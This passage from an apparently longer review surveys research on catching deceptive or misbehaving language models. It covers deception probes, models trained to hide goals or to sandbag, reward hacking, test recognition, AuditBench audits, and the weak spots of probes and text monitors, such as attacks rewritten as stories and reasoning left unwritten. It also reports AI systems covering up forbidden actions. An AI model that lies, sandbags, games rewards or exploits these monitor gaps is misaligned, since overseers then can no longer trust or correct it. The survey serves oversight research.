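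The probes also mistakenly fired on honest confessions of earlier deception, and fired more on text about deception than on unrelated text, which suggests that they partly detected the topic.

The reported catch rate may also be too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the catch rate at 1% false positives fell to 73.2%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the AUROCs.

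### Different lies, different probes

"Deception" includes white lies, bluffs, evasions and forged evidence, and a single probe may not detect all of them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this on ten datasets with a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. They trained on true statements, each placed after an honest or a deceptive instruction. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe might receive only "The blue whale is the". The remaining text didn't show whether the sentence would end truthfully, so the probe had to learn from the effect of the instruction.

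The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.5% for the set of facts and 2.7% for the layer.

A probe with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on a small validation set, raised this by 0.032. Natarajan and colleagues instead gained 0.108 when they picked the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at specific kinds of deception, but they picked these probes after seeing the results, which inflates this gain. In a fairer test, they generated new examples of 16 kinds of deception and used the probe designed for each kind, which beat the standard probe in 12 of the 16.

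In one dataset, the model lies under pressure about facts it knows, for example as a company spokesperson. The standard probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, so it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The best targeted probe reached 0.697. Probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained directly on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, though quirks of the datasets may explain some of that. The activations apparently contained plenty of information about deception, but the direction a probe learned from one kind of lie often did not distinguish another kind from honest replies.

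Other recent papers describe the same fragility in probes. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe that is nearly perfect on data like its training data can do worse than chance on other data, and probes have mistakenly learned to detect negation, writing style or how probable a text is. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing only the style reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance accuracy. Training on varied styles restored nearly perfect detection.

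*The Geometry of Lies* notes that on Liars' Bench, a large collection of lies by language models, a language-model judge that read the transcripts was the strongest detector overall but couldn't detect lies that depended on what the model knew. Access to the model's internals ought to help with those lies, but *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors often fail to carry over to a new type of lie, particularly when the transcript doesn't reveal the lie.

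### The label problem

To train a probe, researchers need known examples of the deception it should detect. Successful deception goes unnoticed, so they create examples by instructing or training a model to lie.

Both methods can produce false labels. A model that plays a character may temporarily adopt the character's beliefs, and so not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, but it may have learned to believe the claim or just to repeat it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For example, one model that was meant to believe its user was female still assumed the user was male in 23% of new situations.

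Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose beliefs were easier to check. One secretly believes that the user is a woman. When the user asks it to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, the model reasons that it should use feminine endings, and does so. When the user directly asks what gender they are, the model writes in its reasoning that it knows the answer but should deny it, then replies that it has no information about this.

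They compared detectors on these models and on models that they had merely instructed to lie. The first probe in the table uses Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method. The second probe uses the activation at the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?" The third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is 0.5.

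| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-or-deceptive probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three got much worse on the trained lies. The first probe still ranked cases moderately well, but the alarm threshold that Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary chat was almost useless. A developer could move the threshold with some labeled examples of the new lies, but would not have them.

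A language model that read the visible reasoning as well as the replies had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The test favored this monitor, because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They describe the difficulty as circular, because researchers can't confirm that a model is lying unless they already have some way of detecting what it believes. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can find.

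To show with 95% confidence that a probe catches at least 95% of lies, researchers would need to test it on 59 known lies and find no misses, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Even with perfect labels, the result would apply only to lies like those tested, not to kinds of lies that nobody has collected.

### Two models, one denial

*Telling FIBS* describes a way to reduce the label problem. FAR.AI's researchers trained probes mainly on falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the conversation, such as the result of a search. Any competent reader can label these, and the labels are the same for every model. This let them assemble 163,016 conversations, far more than in most deception studies. They then tested whether the probes could also detect lies that the transcript doesn't expose.

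They first tried the probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, only slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the strongest text monitors, which had access to the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

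The difference was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor built on Kimi K3 did. Commercial providers blocked many of the requests made by some text monitors, so those monitors' scores are weak evidence of how well the underlying models could have done without the blocking.

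The sabotage itself was visible in the actions, though. A cleaner test of concealment used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell which denials were lies. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

Over eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC of that type of probe was 0.908. But the researchers also tried asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of an admission and a denial. The median for this method was 0.913. The model's written answer could still be a denial every time, since the method uses only how strongly the model favored it. Where a provider offers output probabilities, then, an outsider could have done about as well as the probe on these models.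 (On the sabotage tests, the best probes did beat this method at the strict threshold.)

Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, who had found detection much harder. The newer probes had far more training data, and most had more capacity. But the researchers also kept only denials that a reader of the model's reasoning clearly classified as honest or dishonest. It isn't clear how much each difference contributed to the better detection.

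The probes still missed some hidden goals. On a model trained to do badly at mathematics, the probe's AUROC was 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the bad behavior, which suggests that the model didn't otherwise link the question to this behavior. Another model promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe detected almost all of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. A probe can detect only what the model represents at that moment, so it may find nothing if the model is tested in the wrong setting.

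### Searching for planted behaviors

A monitor scores one run at a time for a failure that someone has already defined, while an auditor has the harder job of working out what is wrong with a model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested in *AuditBench* whether internal tools help auditors do this. They gave each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior, succeeding if any guess was right.

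Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tools were all black-box. In each, a second model wrote many varied prompts, ran them on the target and gave the agent the results.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Varied prompts, target continues a raw text | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts, target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
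| Varied prompts, target continues a reply someone else began | 51.6% |
| Pushing the target's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The same three black-box techniques did not help when the agent had to write its own prompts. The improvement came from the volume and variety of the prompts.

Internal tools helped on the easiest target models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The five internal tools raised the success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the models with the stronger training.

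One of the easier targets was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in one of 16 attempts with conversation alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about AI governance, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. With each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. Another behavior was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no internal tool helped the agent find it. Having the target write the user's messages revealed the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the imagined users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

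These results measure how well an agent used the tools, not how much information the tools provided. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder returned features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have followed up on those features. Sheshadri and colleagues saw similar failures with black-box evidence, so the problem isn't specific to internal tools.

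### Whether planted behaviors resemble natural ones

Nearly all the evidence on concealment comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to conceal something. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make auditing look too easy. Training a model on a narrow behavior changes a small and readable part of its internal representations, while a behavior that develops gradually over ordinary training could be more spread out. If so, the tests probably overstate the performance of internal tools more than that of behavioral ones, yet the internal tools still performed worse.

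Cooney and colleagues have a related worry that their models' lies may still resemble instructed lies. They wrote instructions for the hidden behavior, recorded how a model followed them, and trained it to act the same way without the instructions. A model that learned to deceive for its own reasons might represent the deception differently, and we can't tell from the results whether that would make it easier or harder for a probe to detect.

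*Telling FIBS* includes the closest thing to a natural case. It tested probes on the false answers that models developed in China often give to politically sensitive questions, a behavior the researchers had not trained into the models themselves. On all but the smallest of the six models tested, every type of probe separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This is encouraging because the probes had learned mostly from artificial examples.

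The researchers made the task easier by using only answers that a judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. They also pooled 90 questions, so part of the score could come from recognizing the question. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was itself a behavioral monitor, since it was an outside model that read the answers and could check them against the facts. Internal access was therefore necessary only if we assume that no independent model was available.

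### Recognizing a test

A model may also behave well only because it recognizes that someone is testing it. The transcript would then look fine but be misleading about how the model behaves in normal use. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 open models on 400 texts, half from evaluations and half from ordinary deployment. The study compared probes, which were simple averages of differences between pairs of example prompts, with each model's answers when asked to classify the texts itself.

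Manek reports AUROC for the probes and accuracy for the models' answers, so the two aren't directly comparable. If a probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, its best possible accuracy on balanced data is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The third column in the table uses this formula for seven of the models.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Equivalent accuracy | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
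|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.72 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.69 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.67 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.69 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.61 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.56 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.79 | 0.508 |

By this estimate, the probe is ahead for nine of the 11 models, about even for Gemma 2 9B and behind for Gemma 2 2B. The largest gap, for Llama 3.2 1B, is the least reliable, because that model gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions. Manek also reported results for the layer that scored best on the test texts for each model, which favors the probes somewhat.

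So these models had information about their situation that they didn't express when asked. This doesn't show that probes are better than behavioral monitoring in general, because the clues were in the texts, and a stronger model reading them might have done better than the probes. The labels also record where each text came from, not whether the model took it for a test. Researchers who tried to measure that belief would face the label problem again.

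### If models write down less of their reasoning

Today, a model's visible reasoning often reveals what its reply conceals, but this may not last. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the new models it tests before release. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. In the technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

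As written reasoning becomes less informative, transcript readers will lose some of their best evidence, and internal access will become more valuable by comparison. But probes won't become more accurate, and AISI warned in a May 2026 report that human-interpretable internal representations may not last either. With less visible reasoning, failures would also be even harder to label reliably. Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning to confirm that their models were lying, and without it they would have had a harder time checking whether a probe's alarms were right.

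## What internal access costs, what else it buys and how much to invest

When a probe and a behavioral monitor catch about the same failures, it makes sense to choose the one that uses less compute. A probe can't use less than a behavioral monitor that only counts tokens. But if the behavioral monitor is a language model that reads every transcript, replacing it with a probe that performs equally well can save nearly all of that compute.

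### Why a probe takes so little computing

A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a text monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs one multiplication and one addition for each of the 8,192 values in an activation vector, or about 16,000 operations, which is about a million times fewer.

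McKenzie and colleagues report a saving of about this size for their probes, which detected high-stakes conversations. The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 across the test sets, comparable to that of text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Text monitors with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better.

A probe adds little computation during a run because it reuses activations that the monitored model has to compute anyway. Using a probe to search old transcripts can take much more computation or storage. If a company has discarded the activations, it has to run the transcripts through the whole 70-billion-parameter model again. That takes about 140 billion operations per token, almost nine times what the 8-billion-parameter text monitor needs. If the company keeps the activations, one layer's vector takes up about 16 kilobytes per token at the usual precision, thousands of times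 more than the text.

A probe's score is also ready almost as soon as the model has processed a token, which matters if an alarm has to block an action before it happens. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is cheating to get a higher reward. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent test would be more convincing.

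McKenzie and colleagues' results are evidence that probes save compute, but not that activations contain information missing from the text. GPT-4o labeled the conversations by reading them, so a good reader could in principle find everything the probes were trained to detect. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states show up only in activations. A single word could also cause their probe to raise a false alarm. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency".

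Training the probes on a few labeled conversations from the setting where they would be used helped a lot. As few as 32 improved them, and with more they outperformed the best text monitor that worked from instructions alone. But McKenzie and colleagues didn't train the text monitors on the same examples, so it isn't clear which kind of monitor would have gained more.

### Letting a probe choose what the text monitor reads

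A company can also use both monitors in a cascade, running the expensive one only on doubtful cases. The probe scores every case. Those below a low threshold pass, those above a high threshold raise an alarm, and the rest go to the text monitor. If 8% of cases fall between the thresholds, the text monitor does about 8% of the work it would do alone.

A cascade can be more accurate than either of its monitors if the two make different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues found large differences between monitors that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text monitor, with the probe they selected for further tests.

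| Type of prompt | Error | Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Miss | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Miss | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | Miss | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Miss | 20.7% | 42.5% |

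The probe was better at harmless security questions and jailbreaks (prompt changes that get around a model's safety training), while Flash was much better when the harmful intent emerged gradually or a story disguised it.

Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into a weighted average in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash scored 2.04%, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, and the selected probe 2.64%, though the probe ran at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Flash and Pro did better than every probe in the detailed results, although the paper also includes the claim that one probe outperformed all the language models.

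A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars are wide and overlap, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best operating points using the test results. Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every level of spending, even though Kramár and colleagues didn't count Pro's extra reasoning in its cost.

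In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, a cascade matched a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter text monitor while running that monitor on only 40% of the conversations. But no cascade beat their strongest text monitor used alone, so in these tests the probe saved money without raising the highest accuracy.

The first stage also limits what a cascade can catch. If the probe passes 30% of attacks disguised as stories with high confidence, those attacks never reach the text monitor, and the cascade can catch at most 70% of this kind of attack. A company worried about a particular kind of failure should therefore check how the probe scores it, even if the cascade performs well on average.

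A length counter or a small text classifier could replace the probe as the first stage if it were accurate enough. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the smallest text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had a weighted error of 3.71%. It did worse than the best probes and cost far more to run.

### Access, labels and upkeep

Besides computing power, an internal-access monitor needs the model's activations, which customers of closed models usually can't buy. They would have to either persuade the provider to run the probe or switch to an open model, and switching could easily cost more than any monitor would save.

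Developing a good probe also takes work. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a plain linear probe had a weighted error of 6.18%, more than twice that of their best designs. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, although choosing the right design mattered far more. Their better designs had errors of about 2.5% after training only on short prompts. A probe trained on long prompts had an error of 2.4%, but training it cost 22 times as much. The text monitor needed much less development. They used an instruction that other colleagues had already written, and the eight alternatives they tested were not significantly better.

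A developer has to repeat most of this work for each new model, unless Bakker and Louizos's anchor distances can make the old probe work on the new model. Computing those distances requires the new model's activations but no new labels. A developer with several old models can also test each one's probe on the others and use the probe that transfers best on the new model.

When transfer works, it saves a lot of labeling. In predicting whether solutions to math problems would be correct, transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.779 for ordinary probes trained on 2,000 labeled solutions from the new model. On a test of general knowledge, a probe moved from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion scored 0.948, while a probe trained directly on the larger model scored 0.960. A developer could then do most experiments on the small model.

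But the same method failed on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Transferred probes for mathematics scored 0.524 on it, close to chance, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in this test that sends each token through a selection of specialized subnetworks, which might explain the failure, but it also differs from the others in many other ways. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses when they measured how many cases the probes caught at a 10% false-positive rate. A monitor that raises alarms works at a fixed false-positive rate, so AUROC overstates how well the probes would transfer in use.

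### What five more points of recall are worth

Suppose a company runs an agent a million times a year and 1% of the runs fail. Its behavioral monitor catches 40% of the 10,000 failures, with a false-positive rate of 1%. An internal-access monitor with the same false-positive rate would catch 45%, or 500 more. Each monitor would raise 9,900 false alarms.

Let $N$ be the number of runs, $p$ the failure rate, $\Delta$ the increase in recall (the share of failures caught) and $C$ the added yearly cost. The new monitor pays for itself when each extra catch is worth at least

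$$v = \frac{C}{N\,p\,\Delta}.$$

If the new monitor adds $100,000 in costs, this is $100,000 divided by 500, or $200. The value of a catch is the harm avoided minus the cost of checking the alarm and acting on it. If nobody can act on the alarm, the catch is worth nothing. The early monitors of coding agents, for example, were far too inaccurate to make stopping runs worthwhile.

The answer depends heavily on the failure rate. The table's third column keeps the added cost at $100,000. The last column assumes the only added cost is checking random runs, at $5 each, to find 200 failures to train on.

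| Failure rate | Extra catches | Break-even value, fixed cost | Break-even value, labeling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 1% | 500 | $200 | $200 |
| 5% | 2,500 | $40 | $8 |
| 10% | 5,000 | $20 | $2 |

Under the second assumption, making failures ten times rarer raises the break-even value a hundredfold, because each labeled failure costs ten times as much to find and the monitor catches a tenth as many extra failures. Staging failures or searching only suspicious runs would lower the labeling cost, but either could give the probe unrepresentative examples.

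The company could also get the same 500 catches by lowering the alarm threshold of the monitor it already has. If that monitor's scores are normally distributed, with the same spread among failures as among successes, lowering the threshold enough to reach 45% recall raises the false-positive rate from 1% to about 1.4%, which adds about 3,900 false alarms. At $5 per check, these would cost roughly $20,000, compared with $100,000 for internal access. Paying for internal access would make sense only if each false alarm cost more than about $26.

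This comparison hardly depends on the failure rate, because nearly all runs succeed whether the rate is 0.1% or 1%. It does depend on what a false alarm does. If an alarm only sends a transcript to a reviewer, lowering the threshold does fairly little harm. If an alarm blocks a paying customer's request, the company may refuse to accept a false-alarm rate above 1%, and a better monitor is then the only way to catch more failures.

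Under the same assumption about the scores, the improvement from 40% to 45% corresponds to a rise in AUROC from about 0.93 to 0.94. This gain is far below the 0.05 margin that Subhnil and colleagues required, but could be worth paying for at this scale if false alarms are expensive.

But a gain this small is hard to confirm. Suppose that 10% of failures trigger only the internal monitor and 5% trigger only the behavioral one. The company would then need about 230 labeled failures for a measured gain of five points to differ significantly from zero. With 100 failures, it couldn't tell whether the internal monitor was an improvement.

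### Explaining, repairing and auditing

The break-even value covers only prediction. Researchers also want internal access so they can explain why a model failed, change its behavior and look for problems before release. A tool can be useful for these purposes even if it is a poor monitor.

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in English. In Denamganaï's tests, a monitor that read these descriptions did far worse than one that read the transcript. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the technique helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It helped diagnose several worrying behaviors and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

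The two results are compatible because auditors and monitors use descriptions differently. If only one in five descriptions leads to a real problem, an auditor who can test all five still finds it. But if four out of five of a monitor's alarms were false, they might overwhelm its reviewers, depending on how many runs it watched.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that AI agents with access to the descriptions outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. But in AuditBench, black-box tools outperformed all the internal ones. The studies used different tools and tasks, so the value of internal access for auditing remains uncertain, and failure-prediction scores wouldn't show how useful it is for that purpose.

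Access to activations also lets researchers change a model's behavior, which a monitor can't do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to zero because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. A monitor trained to predict misbehavior in the original tests would have had no failures to learn from. The rate in normal use may not be 8%, because altering activations can also cause behavior the model wouldn't otherwise show.

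In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons, the small units inside a model's layers, to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They were more helpful for examining "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Developers often judge these methods by whether the model does worse on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Both can lower the test score, but someone may later be able to recover hidden knowledge.

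Some uses require an explanation, however accurate the predictions are. Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* mentions mortgage decisions, which the law sometimes requires lenders to explain. A failure monitor wouldn't meet that requirement.

These aims need their own tests. If an explanation of a failure is right, for example, removing the supposed cause should make the failure less common. An audit tool should help people find more hidden problems than they would find without it in the same time and for the same money. Few studies besides AuditBench have run such comparisons.

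### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Much of the argument about funding concerns sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a model's activations. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to a concept people can understand. A monitor could then use a few of these features instead of thousands of activation values that are hard to interpret, which should help it generalize to new data.

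This hope mostly didn't work out. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, predicted that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would transfer better to unfamiliar data, but found that they generally didn't. The autoencoders also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. McKenzie and colleagues chose ordinary probes for their study, citing doubts raised by Kantamneni and others (2025) about the reliability of sparse autoencoders for monitoring.

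Nanda and colleagues partly blame the way their team measured progress. They had tracked how closely the features reproduced the original activations and how few features were active at once. The team couldn't tell from better scores whether the features were useful, and it learned more once it tried them on practical tasks.

Monitoring may also be the wrong test for sparse autoencoders. If researchers already have labeled examples of a failure, a probe can learn directly from the activations, and converting them into features may lose useful information. Subhnil and colleagues' transcoder, which uses similar features, is an exception, since it predicted better than ordinary activations did. Sparse autoencoders could help more when researchers don't know what to look for. In AuditBench, one helped the agent find a hidden bias against AI regulation, although black-box tools did better.

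### The argument over funding

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made one of the best-known cases for spending more on interpretability. His essay compares the long-term goal to an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years but worried that very powerful AI might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

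The essay cited progress in mapping models as evidence. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, although Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. The most practical evidence was an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. The essay doesn't compare their results with what the same teams could have done without the tools.

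A month later, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued for spending less on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behavior through its individual parts. They pointed to more than a decade of promising results that didn't last. For instance, saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that drove a model's decision, but a 2020 study found that some maps barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random values. In another case, researchers spent months finding the components that a large DeepMind model used for one task, but those components explained less of its behavior when the format of the task changed slightly.

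Nanda and colleagues would answer that interpretability has produced useful results, such as the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a good reason to work with activations, but it does little to justify reverse-engineering models piece by piece. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the method that worked was subtracting the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, and that the ambitious work on near-complete understanding had been useless for it. The critics and the DeepMind team largely agree on this point.

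Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that full explanations may be impossible, because a modern model's weights take up terabytes and a person can only hold a short explanation in mind. An explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Amodei's essay offers a partial reply, that interpretability isn't all or nothing and each advance makes more problems detectable. An investigator who wants to know whether a model recognized a test doesn't need an account of the whole model. But a scan still couldn't certify a model as safe, since a scan that finds nothing might have missed an unusual case.

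The third criticism concerns what else the money could do. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which reads and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons without explaining each one. Linear probes fit this approach well, so their essay gives no support for abandoning internal access in favor of behavioral monitors. (Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Hendrycks has worked on representation engineering, and Amodei's company has invested heavily in interpretability.)

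Google DeepMind's team has since moved in a similar direction, and now picks problems that matter for safety and measures progress on concrete tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. Under this rule, a tie between a probe and a behavioral monitor would be a reason not to build anything more elaborate for the same task.

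One objection to this change is that a field that funds only work with a visible benefit could miss major discoveries, which often come from curiosity and are hard to justify in advance. The team would leave room for exploratory projects but test the resulting ideas on a concrete task before researchers spend too long on them. It also doesn't claim that ambitious work should stop everywhere. Monitor comparisons provide little evidence about how much of this work to fund, which is a judgment about long-term research.

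Over the past year, Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted from mainly trying to fully understand how models work to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior, while continuing some basic research.

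One of Lindsey's reasons is that behavioral monitors may be good enough today, but their main source of evidence, the model's written reasoning, is getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also points to recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, which a risk score doesn't show.

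A company could treat internal tools as insurance, worth buying if the possible harm is large, even though they add little to today's monitors and may not work once transcripts stop being useful. Waiting would save money at first but make the tools harder to test, because researchers would have less written reasoning to check them against.
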